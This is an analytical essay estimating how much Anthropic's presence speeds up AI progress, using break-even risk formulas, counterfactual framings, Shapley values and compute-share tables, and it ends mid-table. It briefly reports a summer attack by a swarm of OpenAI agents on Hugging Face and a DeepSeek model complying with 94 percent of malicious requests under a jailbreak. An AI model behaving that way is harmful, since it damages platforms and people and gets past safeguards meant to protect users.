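# Estimating how much a safety-focused AI developer speeds up AI progress overall

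## Why the size of the acceleration matters

A safety-focused AI developer is a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time) and gives reducing AI risk as a main reason for doing so. Its defenders argue that somebody will build such systems anyway, and that careful people should be among the builders. Critics reply that another strong competitor speeds up the whole field, which brings forward the dangers the company set out to reduce. Both can be right, and which consideration matters more depends partly on the size of the acceleration. The acceleration is how much earlier, in weeks or months, a specified capability arrives than it would have in the counterfactual, the world in which the developer did not take the action in question. Most estimates use transformative AI as their end point, meaning AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial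 revolution.

The American companies OpenAI (the GPT models), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) build the leading systems. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, compete with them. Most of the debate about safety-focused developers concerns Anthropic, which in late 2026 is at or very near the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on a composite of many tests and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable leads only at its maximum effort setting, and that the top models tie at 62 one setting lower. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks. A company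 level with the leaders might speed them up, but one several months behind could hardly do so, at least through its models alone.

### The argument for racing as a form of safety

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, gives the shortest official version of the argument in one sentence. Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The company calls this a "calculated bet".

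Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the longer case, starting from computing power. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and in 2019 several people who later founded Anthropic had worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as they get larger and are trained on more data. Anthropic expected the largest training runs to use around a thousand times more computation within five years, and thought the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was above 10 percent. It said it might prefer a transition spread over centuries, but had to prepare for the outcome it expected.

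"Coming anyway" can mean that powerful AI will arrive at some point no matter who drops out, or that it will still arrive at about the same date. The growth in computing power is decent evidence for the first, weaker claim. It supports the stronger one only if no single company does much to drive that growth, which is the point in dispute.

Karpf (2026) rejects even the weaker claim, writing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies find it profitable to build. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes a middle position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants governments and companies to slow it down together. If they can, the date can be changed, and one company's effect on it is worth measuring.

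The next factor is the good that a careful developer does by being at the frontier, and the research benefits are the most concrete part of it. Anthropic argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of this would have to come from large models too. It also argued that renting access to another developer's model would not be enough, because work such as interpretability (reverse engineering what goes on inside a network) requires researchers to develop the models themselves.

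Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in industry norms, in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market forces push the others to copy it. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This is testimony from an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible, and Mowshowitz, a critic, calls it a cool dynamic.

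The policy part of the argument also has a recent test case. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, recommended similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits a race to the top, but the accord could also have been a response to an attack that summer by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the attack as one of his two reasons for changing course. An incident like that would have pushed governments towards outside oversight even without Anthropic's example, so Anthropic can claim some of the credit but probably not all of it.

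Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that the political system in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set those rules. Applying this reasoning about countries to companies requires a further argument, since an American lead does not require any particular American company.

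The argument depends on the developer's presence adding little to the speed of AI progress, which Anthropic's public statements treat more as an obligation than as a finding. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off, wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, and said that it generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable. It did not estimate how much acceleration would remain. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, his reading notes on the essay, complains that it does not discuss anyone's incentives to accelerate or how Anthropic's actions will affect other labs.

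Defenders can appeal to replaceability, the extent to which others would have done the same work without the developer. If replaceability is high, the developer's absence would change the timing of AI progress very little. Critics can answer that building a better system also helps rivals. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in an Effective Altruism Forum essay on when acceleration is acceptable, note that a new state of the art may speed up other people's research by showing that it is feasible, even if its makers keep their methods secret.

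Amodei and his critics now agree that a safety-focused developer speeds up AI progress; Amodei himself grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The two sides disagree about how large the effect is and whether the benefits are worth it. Evidence about releases, investment and staff can address the size of the effect, but the rest of the dispute depends mostly on judgements about catastrophes that have not happened.

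### The break-even calculation

Suppose that a developer's presence removes $B$ percentage points from the probability of an AI catastrophe, through its research and its influence on norms and policy. Suppose also that it brings transformative AI forward by $m$ months, and that each month adds $c$ percentage points, because researchers and governments have less time to prepare. The net change in risk is

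$$\Delta R = mc - B$$

so the developer lowers risk on balance only if $B > mc$. The break-even acceleration is $B/c$ months.

In an invented example, the developer removes 1 percentage point of risk and each month of acceleration adds 0.1 point, so the two effects cancel out at 10 months of acceleration. An acceleration of 3 months would add 0.3 point, for a net reduction of 0.7 point, while 15 months would add 1.5 points, for a net increase of 0.5 point.

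The threshold moves a great deal with the inputs. The figures below are just as invented, and give the break-even acceleration in months.

| Risk removed by the developer | 0.02 point added per month | 0.1 point added per month | 0.5 point added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 point | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 point | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 points | 150 | 30 | 6 |

Somebody in the bottom left corner doesn't need to care whether Anthropic sped up AI progress by two weeks or two years, while somebody in the top right corner will object even to two weeks. Measuring the acceleration can therefore change the minds only of people in between.

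People dispute every term, including the risk removed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the practices at Anthropic's "top" still "woefully inadequate", so bringing other companies up to them would remove little risk. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the case of a critic who wants employees to treat Anthropic more like a normal frontier lab racing on capabilities, partly because its governance seems unlikely to hold under real pressure. On that view, $B$ may be close to zero.

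Mowshowitz also argues that a company can get others to improve from second or joint first place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, but says the effect is weaker from there. The harms and benefits of leading therefore need to be calculated separately from those of being present. If 0.8 of the invented 1 point of benefit were available from second place, leading would add only 0.2. At a harm of 0.1 point per month of acceleration, leading would stop being worthwhile once it added more than 2 months.

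Hobbhahn and Räuker list considerations that raise or lower the risk added per month. Someone who thinks alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is very hard will want as much time as possible and will count each lost month as a large harm, while someone who thinks the problem is already solved would welcome acceleration. Hobbhahn and Räuker add that very few people in their community hold the second view, and they found none of the main positions clearly superior. Acceleration could also bring the benefits of AI sooner. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and anyone who counts such losses will subtract something from the harm of each lost month before comparing it with $B$.

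Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 made little sense, because people could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, $c$ is far higher in 2026 than it was in 2023. Tripling it in the worked example, to 0.3 point per month, lowers break-even from 10 months to a little over 3. As time becomes more valuable, the case for a leading Anthropic therefore depends more on the company adding very little speed.

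The effect of an acceleration also depends on which months are lost, which a single number for acceleration doesn't show. Suppose a developer's early work moved the entire sequence of models forward by three months without changing the spacing between them. Researchers would still have as long as before to study each generation, and the three months would be lost from the earlier, quieter years. If the developer instead shortened the last stretch before transformative AI by three months, researchers would lose some of the time that Amodei says is most useful.

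Both risk terms depend on how hard the safety problem is, so they are not independent. Anthropic distinguished scenarios in which safety proves easy, hard but achievable, or practically impossible. If it is easy, catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and both $B$ and $c$ are small. If it is practically impossible, better techniques remove no risk, and the developer can help only by supplying evidence that persuades the world to stop. The bet looks best in the middle scenario, where Anthropic expected its research to have the most effect.

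The number of months by which Anthropic accelerates AI progress depends on the chosen counterfactual, since a world in which Anthropic never existed differs from one in which it closes tomorrow.

### A shorter race and a worse one

Even if Anthropic's acceleration were shown to be exactly zero, critics would still have an objection, because another competitor can make the race more hostile or careless without making it shorter. For example, a rival with a model ready might plan three months of testing, then release it after one month because a competitor announced something similar. This is a release pull-forward, meaning that a product comes out earlier than planned. The underlying capability may not have arrived any sooner, but the public still gets a system that had a third of the planned testing.

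Anthropic describes nearly this mechanism in its paper on China. It argues that when Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, private companies in both countries are likely to feel more pressure to release quickly and skip prudent safety measures, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The same reasoning applies to competitors within one country, so OpenAI and Google can feel this pressure from Anthropic.

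The evidence Anthropic offers is weaker than the argument. The company reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that in a government test one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These figures show that some of the pursuers take less care, but not that the close race made them careless. Showing that would require comparing the same company under more and less pressure.

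Besides speeding up AI progress, a safety-focused developer could make competition more hostile. A respected company that says publicly that its side must secure a commanding lead may convince other companies and governments that there is a race worth entering, and may make later agreements harder to reach. Anthropic answers that talks with China go best from a position of strength. Amodei insists that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running both races at once, and that rivals copy its speed along with its safety practices.

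The calculation can include this effect as one more term, $W$, the risk that the developer adds by making the race worse at any given date. Break-even then becomes $(B - W)/c$. With the invented inputs from before and a $W$ of 0.4 point, the developer can speed up progress by 6 months before it does net harm, down from 10. If $W$ reaches 1 point, any acceleration does net harm. A small acceleration therefore helps the defenders' case, but they would still have to show that Anthropic's presence does not lead its rivals to test less.

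## Choosing what to compare with what

Two people can agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about how much it speeds up AI, because one is considering what would have happened if it had never been founded and the other what would happen if it closed. Making an estimate therefore requires first choosing an action, a counterfactual, an outcome and a period.

### The four choices

The action can be anything the developer or one of its employees does, such as founding the company, releasing one model, operating for another year, stopping now, or hiring one more employee. The effects of these actions differ enormously in size. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) guessed at the effect of his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He worked on early language models and on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's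 ratings of their output. He would "wildly guess" that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, so a typical employee's effect is presumably much smaller.

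The counterfactual is what would have happened instead. For Anthropic there are at least four candidates:

- The founders stay at their old employer, OpenAI. Their research continues, but the field has one competitor fewer.
- Anthropic merges into a rival, which gets its people, models and chips all at once.
- Another start-up takes its place, raises money from the same investors and competes in much the same way. Anthropic's own effect is then close to zero.
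- Anthropic closes and its chips go to the highest bidder, while its staff scatter. The effect depends on who buys the chips and who hires the staff.

Some estimates implicitly use a fifth world for comparison, in which the people, money and chips disappear. This world makes the calculation easiest, but it is the least likely to have happened.

The outcome might be the release date of a product, the date a capability first exists anywhere, or the date of transformative AI. A single decision can move these dates by different amounts, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos model. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This moved the product date by four months but left the capability date unchanged,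 because the model already existed in February. The date of transformative AI may have moved by anything from nothing to a few months, depending for instance on whether rivals had to see the model in use before they could imitate it.

The choice of period determines whether an estimate covers the effect the developer has already had or the effect it will have. A critic writing the company's history wants the past effect. A board deciding whether to train another model, or an engineer deciding whether to take a job there, can change only the future effect.

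### Anthropic under three specifications

The table fixes all four choices in three different ways. Its last column contains rough judgements, and no one has measured any of them.

| Action | Counterfactual | Outcome | Period | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding Anthropic in 2021 | The founders stay at OpenAI | Date at which the frontier reached its late-2026 level | Past | Perhaps months earlier |
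| Delaying the next model's training by six weeks | Training starts in November as planned | Date at which the frontier reaches that model's level | Future | Zero to six weeks later |
| Closing at the end of 2026 | Anthropic carries on | Date of transformative AI | Future | Weeks later if rivals take over the staff and chips, more if they or governments slow down too |

If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would have kept building language models. The world would mainly have lacked a separate competitor that raised its own money, bought its own chips and prompted its rivals to respond, and those effects had five years to build up. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, says that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic "probably did significantly shorten timelines". This is an opinion without a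 numerical estimate, and it combines two actions. Amodei would have done his earlier work at OpenAI whether or not he later left, so that part doesn't belong in the table's first row. The effect of founding Anthropic is also smaller if a similar start-up would have existed without it.

The training delay is much narrower. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. A six-week delay in pretraining may not delay the finished model by six weeks. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time. But dozens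 of engineers have already moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, which could slow the model further. And if OpenAI or Google reaches the same level first, the delay doesn't change how quickly the frontier advances to that level.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the counterfactual here. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It still argues that the schedule moved, because the company's October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, mentioned a delay of more than a month.

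The effect of closing depends on how the company closes. In a quiet sale, rivals would hire most of the researchers and take over the chips. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that the company instead close with a public announcement that its product could end the human race and that nobody knows how to make it safe. The essay argues that governments and rivals would find this hard to ignore from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It concedes that a shutdown would probably not lead directly to regulation or a joint slowdown, and suggests as an alternative that the company spend all its money on safety research and coordination. That would also keep its staff and chips away from rivals until the money ran out.

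Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quiet closure delays transformative AI by 3 weeks. If a loud closure has the same direct effect plus a 10 percent chance of setting off a 12-month industry-wide slowdown, the expected delay grows by about 5 weeks, to about 8 weeks. Most of that delay comes from other people's reactions, about which there is very little evidence.

### When someone else would have done it

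The usual reason for expecting a small effect is replaceability. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." The word "nearly" matters. Take a result that the developer reached first, at date $t_d$, and suppose that without the developer some rival would have reached it at date $t_r$. The acceleration is

$$a = t_r - t_d$$

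and a rival who finishes three months later leaves an acceleration of three months. Replaceability brings the figure to zero only if the rival would have finished by the same date.

The claim that someone else would have done the work anyway requires a particular rival that had the people, chips and money for it, and wanted to do it. The rival must also have been able to succeed without learning from the developer, since copying a result is poor evidence that a company would have found it alone. It helps to replace "someone" with the rival's name and the date by which it would have done the work.

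Uncertainty about when someone else would have taken the same step tends to raise the estimated acceleration. In another invented example, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival would have been one month behind and a 10 percent chance that nobody would have tried the idea for two years. The expected acceleration is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 24 = 3.3$ months, of which 2.4 months come from the unlikely case. The chance of a two-year wait is surely tiny for a standard step such as training a somewhat larger model, but it may not be for an unpopular research idea that a few people pushed through.

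The gap between companies gives a first guess at $a$. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking write-up of Amodei's November essay, reports his view that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, no single Anthropic result is likely to have brought a capability forward by years. But the gap may understate the acceleration if rivals are close behind partly because Anthropic showed them what works. It may also overstate it, since without Anthropic, rivals would have had some of its researchers and chips and might have moved faster.

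Amodei's overall case also depends on Anthropic's safety work being harder for rivals to replace than its capabilities work. If rivals would have built equally capable models at about the same time anyway, Anthropic adds little speed, but if they would also have done the same safety research by then, it adds little safety either. This difference is plausible, since every AI company has a commercial reason to make better models and a weaker one to study how they might go wrong. It is less plausible for safety work that also makes products better, such as RLHF.

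### A large past effect and a small future one

An event is overdetermined when it has more causes than it needs, so that removing one changes nothing. Christiano argues that RLHF became more important over time, and that its use by somebody also became increasingly overdetermined. A company's contribution can become overdetermined in the same way. In 2021 few organizations were training large language models, and a new one noticeably increased the number of people working on them. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Google, Meta and many investors had strong reasons to spend heavily on AI with or without Anthropic.

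A second reason is that closing a company doesn't undo what it has already done. Rivals have seen its models, investors have paid for data centres, and researchers it trained will keep their skills wherever they go. With invented dates:

| History | Transformative AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Nobody founds Anthropic | January 2032 |
| Anthropic operates from 2021 onwards | July 2031 |
| Anthropic operates from 2021 and closes at the end of 2026 | August 2031 |

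If Anthropic's existence brings transformative AI forward by six months, but five of those months are already lost, closing the company now would recover only one. Someone could therefore regret its founding and still see little point in closing it. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* takes roughly this position. Its author is "mad about the previous stuff" but thinks that Anthropic now shortens timelines "at least a little", though not that much.

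Defenders can mix up the periods as easily as critics. Amodei describes aiming to reduce the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't ...". That is the right comparison for judging whether founding Anthropic was a good idea, but even if the company had clearly succeeded by that measure, its board couldn't use that result to decide whether to train the next model.

The future effect could also be larger. Anthropic was a small start-up in 2021 and is now one of the leaders. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, removing one of two leading developers matters much more than removing one of five. His argument is weaker now that Google has released four Gemini 4 models, between mid-October and 18 November.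 According to Freedom Bunker, Google claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

AI's growing role in building new AI also increases the future effect. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly for this reason. If each generation of models helps build the next, another year of work by a leading company may speed up progress more than a year did in 2021. But rivals have the same advantage, and a change made close to transformative AI has less time to spread through investment and hiring. The future effect is probably smaller than the past one if several rivals stay level with Anthropic, but there is much less reason to expect a smaller effect if they fall behind.

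### Sharing the credit

So far, a developer's effect has meant the difference that removing it would make. When several developers contribute to the same result, these counterfactual effects may not add up to the developers' combined effect. Suppose two labs, A and B, together bring a capability forward by 12 months compared with a world that has neither. If either lab alone would have produced it by the same date, removing just one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero. If the capability needed both labs, removing either one loses all 12 months, so the two effects add up to 24 months.

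The arithmetic is correct. A counterfactual effect is the difference that removing one lab alone would make, and the effects of different labs don't have to add up to any particular total. Calculating shares that do add up requires a different quantity.

The most common choice is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine the participants joining one at a time, and note how much each adds to what the earlier ones could already achieve. The Shapley value of a participant is the average of its added contribution over all possible orders of joining:

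$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P) \big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants, $P$ is the group that joined before participant $i$ in a given order, and $v$ is the number of months by which a group brings the capability forward.

Two labs can join in only two orders. If either lab alone is enough, the first to join adds 12 months and the second adds nothing. Lab A adds 12 in one order and 0 in the other, for an average of 6 months. If both labs are necessary, the first adds nothing and the second adds 12, so the average is again 6.

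The table adds a more realistic case, in which either lab would have succeeded alone but later. All figures are invented and in months.

| | A alone | B alone | Both | Counterfactual effect of A | Counterfactual effect of B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
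| Either succeeds, but later | 10 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

In the last row, A adds 10 months if it joins first and 4 if it joins after B, which averages 7.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for using these shares. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so each had a counterfactual effect of zero, which seems strange. Their Shapley values are a half each. He also considers ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. If the first release does all the damage, each of the ten can truthfully claim that the other nine would have caused it anyway. The Shapley value gives each of them a tenth of the damage. This is a fair reply to AI companies that each argue others would have done the same in their place, since somebody is responsible for the speed of the race even if no single company could have slowed it.

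*Shapley values an introductory example* gives protection against double counting as the most important advantage of shares. Suppose separate estimates credit OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few famous papers with a year of acceleration each, but the whole field is only two years ahead of where it would have been without any of them. Those estimates can't all be shares, because shares must add up to the total. They could all be counterfactual effects, because several of the causes may have been necessary. Christiano's complaint that Oliver Habryka's attributions add up to far more than the total is therefore a stronger objection if the attributions are read as shares than if they are read as counterfactual effects.

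Shapley values have a weakness too, because they depend on who counts as one participant. In an example from Sempere, a charity's reminders raise the number of people who get vaccinated. For the same vaccinations, the charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. The same problem arises when one AI team splits into two companies.

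The more serious problem for a decision is that a lab's share of the credit doesn't predict what would happen if it closed. In the case where either lab is enough, A's Shapley value is 6 months, but closing A wouldn't delay the capability at all.

The same mistake can lead a lab to choose the wrong safety project. Suppose one project is worth 10 units and a rival will certainly do it anyway, while another is worth 3 units and nobody else will do it. The lab's Shapley value would be 5 for the first project and 3 for the second. A lab that wanted the most credit would therefore duplicate its rival's work, and the world would get 10 units of value instead of 13.

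Sempere objects that counterfactual effects can mislead decision-makers too. He imagines two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, which needs both donations, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. Each donor has a counterfactual effect of 15 in the joint project and only 10 in a separate one, so if both maximize their own counterfactual effect, they produce 15 units in total instead of 20. This problem is real, but it comes from evaluating each donor's choice while holding the other's fixed. If the donors can talk, they can compare the totals for the two plans and choose the one worth 20, without needing Shapley values.

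When AI companies discuss slowing down together, the right comparison depends on whether each lab is deciding alone or all of them are deciding jointly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI would arrive on its current date if any one of three leading labs kept working, but three years later if all three stopped. A lab deciding whether to stop alone should count no delay, even though its Shapley value is one year, because the other two would keep AI on schedule. If the three labs are deciding whether to sign an agreement to stop, they should use three years multiplied by the chance that all of them keep to it.

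## Subtracting the developer's own research and computing power

The simplest way to estimate a developer's effect is to remove its researchers and chips from the total and work out how much slower progress would be. This leaves out every indirect effect, such as rivals working harder because of the competition. Even the direct effect depends heavily on whether AI companies share their discoveries in practice.

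### If discoveries reach everyone

Suppose that whatever one lab learns soon reaches the others. The speed of progress then depends on how much research all the labs do together:

$$v = kI^{\lambda}$$

Here $I$ is the total research input (people, chips and money), $k$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ (lambda) determines how much the speed changes when the input changes. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the input doubles the speed. If $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the speed, because people working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, doubling the input raises the speed by about 41 percent and halving it lowers the speed by about 29 percent.

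Let $s$ be the developer's share of the input and $r$ the reabsorbed share, the fraction of its staff, chips and money that other frontier developers would have used. Removing the developer multiplies the speed by

$$(1 - s(1 - r))^{\lambda}$$

and progress that would have taken 60 months takes 60 divided by this number. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Share of input, $s$ | Reabsorbed share, $r$ | $\lambda$ | Delay to 60 months of progress |
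|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.5 | 3 months |
| 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 7 months |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 15 months |

In the top row, rivals replace half of the missing 20 percent, so the total falls by 10 percent. The speed falls by about 5 percent, and the 60 months become a little over 63. The developer is the same size in all three rows, so the fivefold difference in the delay comes entirely from $r$ and $\lambda$.

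### Anthropic's share

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, publishes the best public figures on computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading labs were using at the end of 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds estimates for a year earlier. The estimates are expressed as multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

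| Lab | End of 2024 | Share of the five | End of 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 26% | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 29% | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 14% | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 17% | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 14% | 615,000 | 10% |

The 20 percent in the example is close to Anthropic's actual share, but the evidence for that share is fairly weak. Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor and so not a neutral source, told its investors how much data centre capacity Anthropic had. The 90 percent range for Anthropic runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million, which would make its share anything from 15 to 26 percent if the other estimates are right. Anthropic's spending suggests a share near the low end. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud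 computing in 2025, about 42 percent of OpenAI's bill, while the memo implies that it had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

Anthropic's share also depends on which total is used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI chips at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Anthropic had only about 7 percent. But many of the other chips run systems that select ads and videos for social media users, which does nothing to advance frontier models. The five-lab total is therefore better, though it leaves out the Chinese labs and so overstates Anthropic's share somewhat.

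Both totals include chips that serve customers. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses to computing for research and training, and $2.7 billion to running models for customers. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing for research, roughly twice as much as Anthropic. Including staff and other costs, OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, and Google reported $16.8 billion for a budget line that is mostly AI research. Anthropic spent at most about $7 billion on research and development, which is everything left after the cost of serving customers. That is at most 16 percent of the three companies' total, and adding Meta and SpaceXAI would lower the figure. Spending is also an imperfect measure, because Google makes many of its own chips and probably pays less than half what companies renting Nvidia's chips pay for the same computing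 power.

Anthropic's share is probably rising. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's computing power also quadruples in 2026 and the other four labs' triples, Anthropic's share will reach about 24 percent.

The next table puts these shares into the formula, again for 60 months of progress. The values of $r$ and $\lambda$ remain illustrative.

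| Basis for Anthropic's share | $r$ = 50%, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 0, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 0, $\lambda$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips, 2025 (7%) | 1.1 months | 2.2 months | 4.5 months |
| Research spending of three companies, 2025 (16%) | 2.6 months | 5.5 months | 11.4 months |
| Chips of five labs, 2025 (19%) | 3.1 months | 6.7 months | 14.1 months |
| Chips of five labs, 2026, projected (24%) | 4.0 months | 8.8 months | 18.9 months |

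### What is known about λ

The exponent comes from the economics of ideas, the study of how research produces growth. The economist Charles Jones included it in his growth models in the 1990s to account for researchers "stepping on toes" by working on the same things. Economists who measure research productivity often divide growth by the number of researchers, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ at 1. Others assume a lower value. These values are mostly modelling choices, and they concern whole economies or industries rather than a handful of AI labs.

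$\lambda$ is hard to measure because ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If inputs double and progress barely speeds up, researchers may have been duplicating one another's work, or the remaining problems may have been harder. Estimates of algorithmic progress (the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given performance) don't resolve this, because they measure the whole field's progress without showing how much would have happened with one lab fewer.

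There are reasons to expect a low $\lambda$ for AI. Only a small part of a lab's research computing goes into training the models it releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Labs that keep their results secret will run many of the same experiments, including the ones that fail, so removing one of these labs eliminates fewer distinct results than its budget suggests. But a lab with an unusual research programme may duplicate very little, and the loss from removing it would be larger than a single average $\lambda$ implies.

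### Inputs that keep growing

The formula is exact only if the total research input stays constant, but at AI companies it has been growing fast. The five labs' combined computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025. With a constant $k$ and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, that should have doubled the speed of progress. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale, has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Each further point seems to take more research than the one before.

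Under those conditions a field soon makes up for a missing lab. If the total input triples every year, a total that is 20 percent smaller reaches any given size only 2.4 months later. The delay to progress can't be longer than that, whatever $\lambda$ is. More generally, with inputs growing at a continuous rate $g$ per year, the longest possible delay in years is

$$\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{1}{1 - s(1 - r)}$$

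If inputs triple every year, the illustrative delays of 3, 7 and 15 months shrink to about 1, 2.3 and 2.4 months, and the value of $\lambda$ then makes almost no difference.

This result depends on growth continuing. Epoch AI argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can outgrow the rest of the industry for only a few years before they use most of the world's AI chips, after which their growth would have to slow unless chip production accelerated dramatically. If total input grew by only 30 percent a year, the longest possible delay from losing 20 percent of it would be about 10 months. Removing a lab shortly before such a slowdown would therefore cause a much longer delay than removing it during the boom. The calculation also assumes that the remaining labs grow just as fast without Anthropic, and that Anthropic's share would have stayed the same. Since its share is rising, the true delay would be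 somewhat longer.

### If only the leader counts

At the other extreme, labs keep everything secret and learn nothing from one another. The frontier is whatever the best single lab has reached. If the leader disappears, the frontier falls to the runner-up's level, and the delay is the time the runner-up needs to reach the leader's level. Removing any other lab doesn't change the frontier, however many chips that lab has.

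The Epoch index gives a rough idea of how far ahead the leader is. Its scale is set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025 scores 150. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came second with 161.7. At 14 points a year, that 0.8-point lead equals about three weeks of progress.

But progress comes in jumps, so the next model good enough to close a three-week gap may be months away. No other company's model had reached Fable's score by 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable's release. The table compares the two measures for each of the three times Anthropic took the lead. It converts points into weeks at 6 points a year for the first two models, the rate Epoch gives for models of that type, and at 14 points a year for Fable.

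| Model | Release | Gap to best rival | Gap in weeks of average progress | Time until a rival scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 0.3 point | 3 | 6 weeks |
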